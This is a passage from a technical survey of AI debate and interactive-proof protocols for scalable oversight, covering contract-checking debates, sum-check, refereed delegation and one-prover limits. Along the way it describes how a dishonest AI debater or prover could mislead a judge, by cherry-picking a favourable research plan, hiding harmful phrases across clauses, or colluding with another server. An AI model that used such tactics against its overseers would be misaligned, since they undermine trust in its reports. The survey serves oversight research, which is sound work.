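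In this protocol, A first announces w, and the debaters then run one of the earlier debates with the pair (x, w) as the input. They use the transcript debate if human answers are consistent and the protocol with stated probabilities if the answers are noisy.

Theorem 7.1 of the 2023 paper covers consistent answers. If M runs in time T and asks l-bit questions, there is an (O(T log T), O(l log T), O(1))-debate protocol with cross-examination in which the honest side, given a witness w, always wins. The theorem as printed gives the debaters' time as O(T), but the proof takes its bounds from the transcript debate, which needs O(T log T) time.

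Theorem 7.2 covers noisy answers. If M is also K-Lipschitz, the costs, completeness and soundness are the same as in the protocol with stated probabilities, again given w.

Both proofs are short. If the claim is true, an honest A announces a w that M accepts, and by the earlier theorems A can defend it. If the claim is false, M rejects whatever A announces, and by the same theorems B can show this. B only has to find a fault in the draft contract that A announced, rather than prove that no acceptable contract exists, which could mean ruling out every possible draft.

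As stated, the theorems concern whether an acceptable contract exists. One surely does for any sensible brief, but the company wants to know whether this particular draft is acceptable. The protocol can also be used to check this when judgement is consistent, because an honest B defeats any draft that M rejects, even if a better one exists. With noisy judgement, the guarantee covers only drafts that M accepts with probability below 1/3 or above 2/3.

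### The contract and its justification

For the supply contract, w consists of the 10,000 clauses and a justification for each. Clause 7,214 might let the supplier raise prices once a year, and its justification might quote clause 310, which caps the rise at 2%. M is the instruction to check that every clause, with its justification, is clearly correct. If B names clause 7,214, the judge sends that clause, its justification and the text of clause 310 to a lawyer.

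M catches only the faults its instructions check for. *The Power Broker*, Robert Caro's biography of the New York official Robert Moses, describes how Moses drafted laws that gave him enormous power through a few well-placed phrases, which the legislators who passed the laws did not notice. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* uses this example to show why experts need to check a law drafted by a language model, and suggests training the drafter against an equally skilled opponent. But such phrases can look harmless one at a time. If the instructions check only single clauses, B has no wrong entry to point out, however skilled it is.

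M could also check whether any two clauses combine badly, and w would then need a justification for each of about 50 million pairs. Checking every group of three would require about 167 billion justifications. Both counts grow polynomially with the number of clauses, so the theorems still apply, but no company could use a document that long.

Letting A write the draft also makes M's sensitivity harder to control when lawyers disagree. Theorem 7.2 requires the Lipschitz condition to hold for every draft A could submit. The procedure that asks 101 lawyers about each clause has a K of about 7 if at least 80% of lawyers agree about every clause. But A chooses the wording and could write clauses that only about 68% of lawyers would accept. K would then be about 33, and a dispute would take more than 20 times as many human answers.

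### When A cannot find a solution

The polynomial limit on the honest debater's time applies only once the debater has w. The theorems don't count the time needed to find w, which can be far longer than the time needed for the debate.

Suppose A claims that the number N from the factoring debate is not prime, and M divides N by a factor that A supplies. If A knows a factor, it wins after a single division. Otherwise it loses, even though the claim is true and a primality test would confirm it quickly. If M were the primality test instead, A would win without supplying a factor. The designer's choice of M therefore affects which true claims A can win.

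Some problems offer no such alternative. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) use a table of random bits with 2ᵐ rows and m columns, where each oracle query reads one bit. The witness is the label of an all-zero row. For m = 100, checking a row takes 100 queries, but any given row is all zeros with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so A would have to search about 10³⁰ rows to find one. About 63% of such tables contain an all-zero row. For those tables, the claim that one exists is true, but an honest A without the label will almost certainly lose.

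Chiesa and colleagues compare the rows to molecules and the columns to tests that a drug must pass. Real test results are not independent random bits, so chemists can search much more cleverly than this. Even so, a verdict against A may mean only that A failed to find a molecule that works.

In their paper on obfuscation, Brown-Cohen and colleagues concentrate on questions for which both "yes" and "no" have checkable proofs. A can then give either answer and support it, if it can find the proof. The contract question is not obviously of this kind, since nobody knows a short way to prove that every possible draft would fail.

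A also has to show its solution to everyone. This is fine for a contract, which the company needs to read anyway, but not for a drug whose structure is a trade secret. Chiesa and colleagues prove that changing the rules of the debate cannot solve this problem in general. In their table, the judge can check a row only by querying it, and the query contains the row's label. Similarly, anyone who asks a laboratory to test a molecule must say which molecule to test.

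### Choosing among acceptable solutions

A can also have too many witnesses to choose from. In the witness version of the caffeine example, the researcher asks only whether caffeine improves learning in college students, and tells A to produce a plan, justify each step and carry it out. The plan and its justification are the witness. M checks that every step is clearly correct and then executes the plan.

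Suppose caffeine has no effect, but 20 plans would all pass the check, and each has a 5% chance of finding an effect by accident. If the plans' errors were independent, there would be a 64% chance that at least one finds an effect. A can try all 20 in private and submit one that finds an effect. Every step of that plan is defensible, so B has nothing to challenge. Plans that draw on the same studies tend to make the same errors, which lowers that chance, but A still gains from being able to choose.

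Li and colleagues give an example of a similar practice that research instructions often fail to rule out: computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then analysing the most surprising one. The theorem does not rule it out either, because one acceptable witness is enough to make the answer "yes". The researcher could require A to commit to a plan before it sees the literature, but a language model may have read much of that literature in training.

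### Every step must be open to human checking

The debaters must be able to write out their reasoning in a form that careful human analysis could have judged, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues call "a key requirement, and limitation". The judge reads only a little of this argument, but the debaters must write out all of it. The theorems reduce very extensive human checking to a small amount, but they do not help with an argument that people could not have checked even with unlimited patience.

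*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the formal results also define correctness by people's judgements. A sound step therefore counts as wrong if lawyers find it unconvincing. An honest A has to justify each clause in terms that lawyers accept, even if it has better reasons of its own.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* uses the extended Church–Turing thesis to answer the objection that some AI reasoning has no human-checkable form. The thesis is the hypothesis that a Turing machine can simulate any physical computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. Human judgement and AI reasoning are both computations, so a human way of doing the AI's computation should be at most polynomially longer. That can still be a large increase, since if the human version takes the cube of the number of steps, 10,000 steps of AI reasoning become a trillion.

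In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), Barnes raises the problem of what models know but cannot explain. One example is unsupervised translation, in which a model learns to translate between two languages from separate texts in each, without any translated examples. Such a model might be right about what a sentence means, but its evidence would be spread over all the text it had read in both languages. It could give the translation as a witness, but not a justification that a person who knows only one of the languages could follow step by step.

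### Software documented in advance

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the burden of this requirement with a system that writes a large change to a piece of software. In a debate where the debaters expand arguments only on demand, A submits the code and B reviews it. B says that a certain function returns a wrong value on a certain input. A traces the function through that input, and B disputes one step, a call to an existing library. A quotes the library's documentation, and B replies that the production system runs a different version of the library. A person can check the version in moments without understanding the rest of the change.

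Under doubly efficient debate, A would have to explain in advance how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this "a significant sacrifice". Suppose each claim about the code rests on ten more specific claims, and it takes five such levels to reach something a person can check. If A had to expand only the disputed claim at each level, it would write ten new claims per level, or 50 in all, compared with 111,110 for the full documentation.

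The documentation has to be this thorough partly because B can only name an entry, not explain its objection. If the problem is the library's version, A's documentation must already state which version the production system runs, and M must include an instruction to check it. An honest A with correct code can lose because it left out such a detail.

In return, a dishonest A can't win with an obfuscated argument, as it could in a simple debate where arguments are expanded on demand. Later protocols, including the one by Li and colleagues, allow this kind of expansion for arguments that are not too fragile.

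### Comparison with step-by-step supervision

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe their 2023 protocols as a type of process-based feedback, in which developers supervise the steps of a model's reasoning as well as its final answer. Outcome supervision gives the drafting system one mark for the whole contract, while process supervision gives it a mark for every clause. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the usual trade-off is that marks for final answers are easy to collect where an automatic check exists but do not show which step went wrong. Marks for steps give more detailed feedback but are harder to collect, and a model can exploit them more easily if their designer specifies them badly.

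Labelling each step often reveals errors that checking only the final answer misses. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) traces this finding to Uesato and others (2022) and Lightman and others (2023), and describes later methods that automate part of the labelling. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) defines a compromise in which the supervisor labels only every kth step. For a draft with one bad clause among 10,000, labelling every hundredth clause takes 100 answers from lawyers and has a 1% chance of including the bad one. When judgement is consistent, a debate needs only one answer, because an honest B picks out the bad clause.

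However, A learns less from a debate than from labels on every clause, which would identify all the bad ones. A draft with 300 bad clauses loses in the same way as a draft with one, and the lawyer's answer identifies only one of the 300.

Developers often save labour by training a second model, called a process reward model, to mark the steps. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that such models can be biased, and that a system in training can learn to exploit their mistakes. In a debate, B also looks for faulty steps, but a person judges the step that B names. B's false alarms therefore do no harm as long as the person judges correctly, but nobody catches the errors that B misses.

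Both methods have trouble with omissions. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models that learned to find the first error in a piece of work, although their training rewarded only the final verdict. An honest B has to do the same. On tasks in which an AI agent takes a series of actions, the models' average accuracy at finding this error rose by 2.5 to 5.4 points, less than in mathematics. The paper attributes the difference to failures that involve no clearly invalid step, such as an action the agent never took or evidence it never gathered.

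A draft contract can fail in this way if it says nothing about late delivery. Every clause may be acceptable, and B can only point to entries that exist. M could ask a lawyer whether anything is missing, but the lawyer would have to read all 1,000 pages to answer. The practical alternative is a checklist in M's instructions that requires A to name the clause on late delivery. The designer must write this checklist before the debate starts, and B can't win by noticing an omission that it doesn't cover.

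## Checking delegated computation when the program is known

Doubly efficient debate takes its name from older research on a problem that involves no human judgement. A client with little computing power sends a program to a server it doesn't trust, and wants to check the answer in far less time than running the program would take. *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017) gives a general method for this, first presented in 2008. One of its examples is a project in which volunteers' home computers scan radio recordings for signs of extraterrestrial intelligence. A malicious volunteer could report that a recording contains no such signs, and the project can't repeat every scan.

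In complexity theory, the client is a verifier and the server is a prover. Theorists have known since the early 1990s that a polynomial-time verifier can check any PSPACE computation by asking a single prover random questions. But the honest prover needed around 2 to the power of S log S steps for a computation that uses S bits of memory, which is about 10²⁰⁰ steps when S is 100. Theorists named this all-powerful prover Merlin, and Goldwasser and colleagues called their less powerful one a muggle, J. K. Rowling's word for a person without magic.

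Goldreich (2017), in *On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems*, calls an interactive proof doubly efficient if the honest prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier runs in almost linear time, only slightly longer than reading the input takes. As in doubly efficient debate, even a dishonest prover with unlimited computing power has only a small chance of convincing the verifier of a false claim. The program also runs in polynomial time, so the verifier could run it itself, and the proof is useful only if checking it is much faster.

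### Checking a sum without adding it up

The method of Goldwasser and colleagues relies on the sum-check protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan designed. A server claims to know the sum of a polynomial over every way of setting its variables to 0 or 1. The client checks the claim by computing the polynomial at a single point. Take

P(x, y, z) = xy + 2yz + 3xz + 1.

The server claims that the eight values of P add up to 20. All arithmetic is modulo 101, so only the remainder after division by 101 counts. In each round, the server sums P over the later variables and sends the resulting polynomial in one variable. The client checks that this polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to the current claim. It then replaces the variable with a random number from 0 to 100, and the polynomial's value at that number becomes the new claim.

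| Round | Server sends | Client checks | Client's random number | New claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8x + 6 | 6 + 14 = 20 | x = 10 | 86 |
| 2 | 22y + 32 | 32 + 54 = 86 | y = 7 | 186, which is 85 |
| 3 | 44z + 71 | 71 + 115 = 186, which is 85 | z = 5 | 291, which is 89 |

The last claim is that P(10, 7, 5) equals 89. The client computes 70 + 70 + 150 + 1 = 291, which leaves a remainder of 89, and accepts.

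If the server claims a total of 21 instead, it can't send 8x + 6, because the values of that line at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 20. It might send 9x + 6, which passes the first check. But 9x + 6 and 8x + 6 agree only at x = 0, so when the client picks x = 10, the server has to defend 96 when the true value is 86. It must then lie again in the next round. The server escapes detection only if one of the client's random numbers falls where the false line meets the true one. Two different lines agree on at most one of the 101 numbers, so the server's chance over three rounds is at most 3/101, or about 3%. With a prime modulus near 2⁶¹, the chance is below one in 10¹⁷.

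The prime-counting debate also splits a total into two halves, and B names the half with the false count. Without B, a client would have to guess which half is false, and over 20 rounds it would follow a single error to the end only about once in a million attempts. In sum-check, the polynomial's values at 0 and 1 are the totals of the two halves, but the client tests a random point on the same line. A lie about either half changes the line almost everywhere, so the client doesn't need to know which half is false. The client does need to know the formula for P, but with 20 variables it computes P once instead of 1,048,576 times.

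### From the output of a circuit to its input

Goldwasser and colleagues apply sum-check to a circuit arranged in layers, with the output at the top and the input at the bottom. Each gate adds or multiplies two values from the layer below. To use sum-check, they turn the values in each layer into a polynomial. For example, if a layer has four gates labelled 00, 01, 10 and 11, with values 3, 5, 2 and 7, the polynomial is

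V(a, b) = 3 − a + 2b + 3ab.

The polynomial V gives the right value at each gate's label, and it can also be computed at other points, such as V(4, 6) = 83. Changing the last gate's value from 7 to 8 adds ab to the polynomial, so V(4, 6) rises by 24. A false value at one gate therefore changes the polynomial's value at almost every point.

Let Vᵢ be the polynomial for layer i, where layer 0 is the output. Let addᵢ(g, u, v) be 1 if gate g in layer i adds gates u and v from the layer below, and 0 otherwise, and define multᵢ in the same way for multiplication. Then

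Vᵢ(g) = Σ [addᵢ(g, u, v) · (Vᵢ₊₁(u) + Vᵢ₊₁(v)) + multᵢ(g, u, v) · Vᵢ₊₁(u) · Vᵢ₊₁(v)],

where the sum runs over all pairs of labels u and v. Once addᵢ and multᵢ are also polynomials, the equation holds at every point g, and the right side is a sum of the kind that sum-check handles. The protocol goes as follows:

1. The server states the output, which is a claim about V₀ at one point.
2. Sum-check reduces this to claims about V₁ at two random points. The server states both values, and the client checks that they fit the formula.
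3. Two claims would become four in the next layer, so the client merges them. The server sends the values of V₁ along the straight line through the two points, as a polynomial in one variable. The client compares it with both claims and picks a random point on the line.
4. They repeat this for each layer until the claim is about the input, which the client knows and can check directly.

If the output is false, the claim at each layer is also false, except with small probability, and the last one contradicts the input.

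For a circuit with G gates in D layers and an input of length n, the client's time is n · poly(D, log G), where "poly" means some fixed power. A million gates in 20 layers need 16-bit labels, so sum-check takes about 32 rounds per layer, or 640 in total. The same number of gates in 1,000 layers needs 10-bit labels but about 20,000 rounds. If every step of the computation depends on the one before, the circuit may have as many layers as the computation has steps, in which case the client saves no time.

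The honest server's time was originally a fixed power of G. Cormode, Mitzenmacher and Thaler reduced it to O(G log G), not much more than the time needed to evaluate the circuit. *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation* (Thaler, 2013) still describes the server's extra work as the main obstacle to practical use.

The client also needs the values of addᵢ and multᵢ at random points, and these values depend on how the whole circuit is wired. Reading a circuit with a million gates would take about as long as running it. If a short program generates the wiring, the server can compute the values and prove them correct with a simpler version of the same protocol. For other circuits, the client can compute the values before the input arrives, because the points depend only on its own random numbers.

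These proofs require exact arithmetic, whereas much scientific and machine-learning software works with rounded numbers. In *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026) adapted the circuit protocol to allow rounding by both client and server. Every check must then tolerate a small error, and a dishonest server could use this tolerance to shrink a large error a little in each round. They therefore set the tolerances backwards from the input layer, so that a large error in the output is still too large to pass the final check. They also choose the random points from the unit circle in the complex plane, where their error bounds hold. Their client always accepts an output close enough to the exact answer and, with high probability, rejects one outside a wider limit. It may accept or reject outputs between the two limits.

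### Long computations with little memory

Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum, in *Constant-Round Interactive Proofs for Delegating Computation*, dealt in 2016 with programs that run for many steps one after another but use little memory. As Goldreich states their theorem, it covers polynomial-time programs whose memory S is below √n. For any constant δ > 0, the client's time is about

n + S² · n^δ,

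leaving out logarithmic factors. The number of rounds does not grow with n, but it rises steeply as δ gets smaller.

The halving debate takes the judge O(S log T) time for a run of T steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this with a one-prover bound of S² · polylog T, which omits the factor n^δ. For S = 65,536 and T = 2²⁰, S log T is about 1.3 million and S² is about 4.3 billion. Simulating the run takes about 21 million operations, so the one-prover proof would save the client no time at this size.

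The single server takes more work to check because nobody points to the error. If the client splits a run into 1,000 segments and only one is false, checking one segment at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it. The proof therefore has to turn a single false segment into many inconsistencies, so that a small sample will find one.

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Doubly Efficient IP = PSPACE*, do this with a table. Each row lists the configurations that one run supposedly passes through, and there are k rows. The server first sends a checksum, a short summary chosen so that any two tables that match it differ in more than 2d rows. If the server is lying, there are two possibilities:

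- The true table differs in more than d rows from every table that matches the checksum.
- Exactly one table within d rows of the true one matches the checksum. The server is then committed to that table, which must contain a false segment. Applying the same protocol to the shorter segments produces a condition that this table fails.

In both cases, the true table is more than d rows away from satisfying all the conditions. A further protocol can replace the table with about k/d of its rows, chosen at random, and these still fail with high probability. Repeating the process leaves a problem small enough for the client to check.

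Goldreich asked in 2017 whether the S² in the client's running time could be reduced to S, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues still listed this as open in 2023. Recent work handles longer computations but has not settled the question. Berger, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Batching Unambiguous Interactive Proofs*, made the first advance in nearly ten years by handling computations with running times of n to the power of √(log n / log log n), up to a constant factor in the exponent. Their informal summary gives the client's time as poly(n) · S, but the formal theorem has S².

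In June 2026 Chen and colleagues extended the range to n^(O(log n)). Their client's time is 2^(O(√log T)) · S², ignoring smaller factors. When T is n^(log n), √log T equals log n, so the first factor is a fixed power of n. For longer runs, it grows faster than any fixed power. The client's time is still quadratic in memory, whereas in the halving debate it is linear.

Goldreich shows that every problem with a doubly efficient one-prover proof can be solved in almost linear memory, because a computer can go through all the possible conversations one at a time. If some polynomial-time problems need more memory than that, they have no such proof. The transcript debate doesn't have this memory limit, because the judge reads only a few entries of the run.

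### Two servers and a binary search

Canetti, Riva and Rothblum used a second server instead of polynomials, in a method called refereed delegation. The client gives both servers the same program and assumes that at least one is honest. Kong, Peikert and colleagues (2019), in *Outsourcing Computation*, build on the method and explain its main tools. In outline, it works like this:

1. Both servers run the program and report the output. If they agree, the client accepts, because the honest server's answer is correct.
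2. If they disagree, the client asks both for a fingerprint of the program's memory halfway through the run. If the fingerprints match, the first disagreement is in the second half, and otherwise it is in the first.
3. The client keeps halving the range until it reaches a single step. The servers agree on the memory before this step and disagree on it afterwards.
4. The client carries out the step and sees which server is right.

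The fingerprint comes from a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string of, say, 256 bits. The function must be collision-resistant, meaning nobody can feasibly find two different pieces of data with the same hash. Sending the hash of its memory therefore commits a server to the memory's contents.

The client must also be able to check a small piece of memory without receiving all of it, so the servers use a Merkle tree. They hash each block of memory, then repeatedly hash the results in pairs until one hash, the root, remains. If the memory has 65,536 bits in 256 blocks, the tree has eight levels of pairs. To reveal one block, a server sends it with eight other hashes, 2,304 bits in total. The client recomputes the hashes on the path up to the root and compares the result with the root both servers agreed on. After carrying out the disputed step, the client updates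 the block and recomputes those hashes to get the correct new root.

For a run of 2²⁰ steps, the two servers send 40 hashes (10,240 bits) during the search and a few thousand more bits for the last step. In the halving debate, A sends 21 full configurations, or about 1.4 million bits.

| Method | Who argues | Time to check | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit proof of Goldwasser and colleagues | One server | n · poly(D, log G) | Few layers |
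| Proof of Reingold and colleagues | One server | n + S² · n^δ | Little memory |
| Halving debate | Two debaters | S log T | One honest debater |
| Refereed delegation | Two servers | log S + log T | One honest server and a secure hash function |

The table leaves out constants and, for Reingold and colleagues, logarithmic factors. The last entry covers settling a dispute but not reading the input or output.

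With a second server, the client needs no polynomials and can handle programs whose steps all depend on one another. The honest server's work is also modest, because each step changes only a small part of memory and the server can update one path in the tree instead of rehashing all of it. In the mechanism of Kong and colleagues, this increases the computation by a factor of about log S.

However, the hash function makes this guarantee weaker than the halving debate's, which holds even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power. A server that could find collisions might reveal a false block that still matched the agreed root. With a secure hash function, a single server is also enough to prove any polynomial-time computation, using a method that goes back to Kilian. Blockchains already use compact proofs of this general type. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai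 and colleagues, 2026) questions whether AI oversight should rely on cryptographic assumptions, citing recent AI results that challenge the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long certain problems take to solve. If those results hold, they also give a faster attack on elliptic-curve cryptography.

### Whether one server will be honest

A client can hire two competing cloud companies and hope that they won't both lie. This is harder to arrange with AI systems. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two models with equal abilities, suitable incentives and at least one truthful participant. Two copies of the same model may also make the same mistake. In refereed delegation, the client would then accept their matching answers without checking anything.

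Kong and colleagues replace the assumption of honesty with payments. If the two servers agree, each receives a small fee. If they disagree, the client runs the binary search and pays the winner much more. Suppose running the program costs $10, the fee is $15 and the prize is $1,000. Two servers could agree to submit the same invented answer and keep $15 each. But either could spend $10 to run the program, report the true result and win $1,000.

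Under their rules, honest computation is the only equilibrium, and the client normally just compares two answers. A client with many programs can send most of them to one server, which nearly halves the cost. The argument fails if the servers can make a binding agreement to share the prize, since neither then gains by betraying the other.

TrueBit, a system designed for the Ethereum blockchain, also uses money to encourage honesty. Someone who submits an answer puts down a deposit, and any other user can challenge the answer before a deadline. The submitter loses the deposit if the challenge succeeds. One weakness, Kong and colleagues point out, is that at equilibrium participants should sometimes skip the work and submit a random answer. If nearly all answers are correct, there is little reason to spend money on checking them.

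Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026), in *Refereed Learning*, note that real applications already use protocols from refereed delegation where parties benefit from telling the truth. They take this as some evidence that the guarantees can hold when both sides are self-interested and neither is assumed to be honest.

### Choosing between two models with one experiment

*Refereed Learning*, which first appeared in October 2025, extends the idea from checking a program to comparing two machine-learning models. Suppose a researcher has two models that predict how proteins interact and wants the more accurate one. Testing a single prediction may require making and purifying the proteins and then imaging them with an electron microscope. Two competing provers, at least one of them honest, help the researcher choose.

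Let h₀ and h₁ be the models, and let f be the true answer for each input. In the simplest version, a model's loss is the fraction of inputs on which it differs from f. A protocol is an (α, η, β)-refereed learning protocol if the chosen model h satisfies

Pr[loss(h) ≤ α · min(loss(h₀), loss(h₁)) + η] ≥ 1 − β.

The main result has α = 1 + ε and η = 0, for any ε > 0. With ε = 0.1, the chosen model's loss is at most 10% higher than the better model's, except with a small probability β. The researcher looks up the true answer for only one input and exchanges (1 + 1/ε²) · poly(n) bits with the provers, where n is the input length. With one prover, the researcher would need the true answer for almost every input to get comparable accuracy.

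Two good models may disagree so rarely that their disagreements are hard to find by random sampling. There are about 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit inputs. If two models that answer yes or no disagree on 1,000 of them, only about one in a billion random inputs will reveal a disagreement. The researcher needs a random sample of those 1,000 inputs, but a dishonest prover would offer only the ones that favour its model.

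Canetti and colleagues solve this with a sampling procedure that the two provers can't bias. In the example, the researcher picks a random number from 1 to 1,000 and asks for the disagreement at that position when the inputs are listed in order. A dispute about the position is a dispute about how many disagreements come before it, so it can be settled by halving the range, as in the prime-counting debate.

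The provers then report the true answer for each sampled input. If they agree on every answer, the answers are correct, since one prover is honest. If they differ on any, the researcher runs one experiment on one disputed input and believes the prover that got it right. If h₀ is right on 60% of the disagreements, a sample of 100 favours it about 98% of the time.

For other ways of measuring loss and for inputs that are not equally likely, the guarantee weakens to a factor of 3 + ε. A version that takes less work also permits an additive error η. With ε = 0.1 and η = 0.001, and ignoring constants, the researcher draws about 101,000 random inputs, and the provers find the true answer for about 101 of them. The researcher still makes only one query, either to the truth or to one of the models. Being able to choose what to test matters because a researcher who only received random inputs with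 their true answers would need at least 1/η of them, so an additive error of zero would be impossible.

The provers may have to test an exponential number of inputs to count the disagreements between two models. Canetti and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable when the models are black boxes. Even if everyone can read the models' code, a general protocol of this accuracy could solve 3SAT, a standard problem in NP, so if the provers needed only polynomial time, every problem in NP would have a fast randomised algorithm. The provers can do much less work when they know something useful about the models in advance, for example that each model's answer depends on only a few bits of the input.

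## Whether one prover can suffice when the computation consults people

Debater B would be unnecessary if a single prover could convince a judge about a computation that consults people. The one-prover proofs in the previous section can't do this as they stand, because they need the complete program and there is no code for human judgement.

### The step that breaks

Suppose a contract has four clauses, numbered 00, 01, 10 and 11, and a lawyer accepts all of them except clause 10. Sum-check, which tests a long sum at one random point, needs a polynomial that equals 1 for each accepted clause and 0 for the rejected one:

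J(a, b) = 1 − a + ab.

At the random point a = 4, b = 6, this polynomial equals 21. The verifier can't get that number from a lawyer, because there is no clause "4, 6" to read, so it has to compute it from all four of the lawyer's answers. If the lawyer had also rejected clause 11, J would be 1 − a, which equals −3 at the same point.

For the 10,000-clause contract, the polynomial has 14 variables, and its value at a random point depends on all 10,000 answers. The prover could state the value, but the verifier could check it only by sending every clause to a lawyer.

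A result relativises if it still holds when every party has access to the same black-box oracle. IP = PSPACE, the theorem that one prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier about any PSPACE computation, does not relativise. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, trace this to a 1994 result by Chang and others about an oracle with random answers. The PCP theorem does not relativise either, since Fortnow constructed an oracle in 1994 for which some NP problems have no proof that a verifier can check by reading n^k bits, for any fixed k.

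The 2018 debate theorem relativises. Its judge, H, examines only statements the debaters have made, so H can query an oracle like any other subroutine. The judge in the transcript debate likewise asks people only about clauses that exist.

In 2025 researchers at the UK AI Security Institute proposed that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. Chen and colleagues adopt this requirement in *How to Avoid Debate*. The reasoning is that we can ask a person questions but can't write the person out as a circuit. The requirement is a rule of thumb, and it doesn't apply when the judge is a known program.

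### What a lone prover cannot do

Barbara and colleagues prove that no other one-prover method solves the problem in general. They consider computations of t steps that can query a random oracle. The verifier must accept true claims with probability at least 2/3 and false ones with probability at most 1/3. For some of these computations, the verifier cannot do this with a number of queries that grows more slowly than t, so it saves little over running the computation itself. More rounds of conversation don't help, nor does assuming that a dishonest prover has limited computing power.

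Suppose that lawyers would accept all 10,000 clauses of the contract. An honest prover says so, and the verifier accepts with probability at least 2/3. Now suppose that lawyers would reject one clause, chosen at random. A dishonest prover can pretend that the answer for this clause is "yes" and otherwise do what the honest prover did. The verifier then receives the same messages as before, and can detect the difference only by asking the lawyers about that clause.

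If the verifier asks about 100 clauses, the bad one is among them at most 1% of the time, so the verifier accepts the bad contract at least 65% of the time. To lower that rate to one third, it has to ask about at least 3,334 clauses. Pretending takes the prover almost no extra computation, so limiting its computing power doesn't help.

A second theorem covers claims that a solution exists. Even if the verifier can make any polynomial number of queries, the prover's messages must be roughly as long as the solution. In the proof, a candidate solution is a t-bit label, and it counts as a solution if t particular oracle answers all begin with 0. For t = 100, there are 2¹⁰⁰ candidates. If the prover sends 50 bits and the verifier makes a million queries, the verifier could look in about 2⁷⁰ places across all 2⁵⁰ possible messages, which covers at most one candidate in a billion. Debates about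 a proposed solution already need messages this long, because A has to announce the whole solution.

In slides on the result, Barbara and colleagues point out that an easily learned oracle is no obstacle, because one can learn it and then use an ordinary proof. Human judgement is partly like this, since the debaters are supposed to predict it. A developer could train a model to imitate lawyers and have a prover work with the model's code. But the proof would establish what the model accepts, and lawyers might disagree with the model.

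### How a second debater escapes

When the contract has a bad clause, an honest B names it, and the judge sends it to a lawyer. A dishonest B can name the same clause when the contract has no bad clause, so the judge may hear exactly the same debate in both cases. The judge can then tell the cases apart by asking a lawyer one question. B's 14-bit pointer to the clause saves the judge more than 3,000 questions.

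Chiesa and colleagues observe that a debate with an efficient honest opponent reduces to a one-prover argument, because the judge can carry out B's strategy itself. However, that strategy queries the oracle about all 10,000 clauses. B only has to predict each answer, while the judge would have to pay a lawyer for it. B is useful because it can search the clauses using predictions alone, and the judge doesn't have to trust what it finds.

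### When a few wrong answers do not matter

Chen and colleagues recover one-prover protocols by restricting either the computation or the oracle. They restrict the computation by requiring it to be ε-robust, meaning that its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. If later questions depend on earlier answers, the knock-on changes don't count towards this fraction.

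They consider this a natural requirement because people make mistakes, and a verdict that a few mistakes could reverse means little. Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend the K-Lipschitz condition on similar grounds, but K-Lipschitz machines tolerate small shifts in the probability of every answer, whereas robust computations tolerate arbitrary changes to a few answers.

Robustness makes spot checks effective. The simplest protocol works like this:

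1. The prover runs M and lists every question with its answer. It sends the root of a hash tree over the list, which commits it to every entry.
2. The prover proves that M outputs "yes" when it receives the listed answers. M doesn't need to consult anyone in this step, so Kilian's one-server method works.
3. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random. The prover reveals them, and the verifier puts those questions to people.
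4. The verifier accepts if the proof is valid and every answer it checked is correct.

If M's true output is "no", the answers the prover lists can lead to "yes" only if more than a fraction ε of them are wrong. A large enough random sample of the answers will then almost certainly include an error.

Suppose a review of the medical literature requires asking people a million questions about individual studies, and its conclusion would survive any 10,000 wrong answers. Then ε is 0.01, and the verifier asks 200 of the questions, chosen at random. If the conclusion is false, more than 10,000 answers must be wrong, and the probability that 200 checks miss all of them is below 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. With 459 checks, it falls below 1%. If each check takes five minutes of a person's time at $500 an hour, 459 checks cost about $19,000, while checking all million answers would cost about $42 million.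 A review with a billion questions would need the same number of checks if its conclusion would survive errors in any 1% of the answers.

An honest prover that makes occasional mistakes will often fail, because the verifier rejects if even one sampled answer is wrong. A prover that predicts people's answers correctly 99% of the time passes 200 checks only about 13% of the time. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the prover has exact access to the same oracle. In practice, the verifier would have to allow a few mismatches and take a larger sample to compensate.

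The contract procedure is not robust, because a single rejected clause reverses the verdict. Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for example by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This doesn't help much when every clause has to pass. Suppose 101 named lawyers judge each clause and 81 of them accept it. Changing 31 answers about one clause would reject the contract, so M tolerates only 30 changes among 1.01 million answers. ε is therefore about 0.00003, and the verifier needs about 67,000 answers. Adding lawyers doesn't reduce that number, because the total number of answers grows as fast as the number of tolerated changes. If each lawyer's answers are fixed, the transcript debate needs only one answer.

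At the other extreme, a task can be so robust that the prover is unnecessary. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that this is true of a simple majority vote, because the verifier could estimate the result by questioning roughly as many people as the protocol requires. A prover is useful when M processes the answers further, as in the medical review's statistics, or uses them to choose later questions.

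### Questions that depend on earlier answers

The hash tree is secure only against provers with limited computing power, but Chen and colleagues also give protocols that are secure against unlimited provers. These use interactive proofs of proximity, in which a verifier reads a few entries of a long list and rejects the list if it is far from every acceptable one. Here the verifier doesn't have the list, so it must ask the prover for those entries and make sure they are genuine.

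This is manageable if M's questions depend only on its input. The verifier can then use the circuit proof of Goldwasser and colleagues to check that each sampled question is the right one, and a person can check the answer, so the prover cannot choose among different lists.

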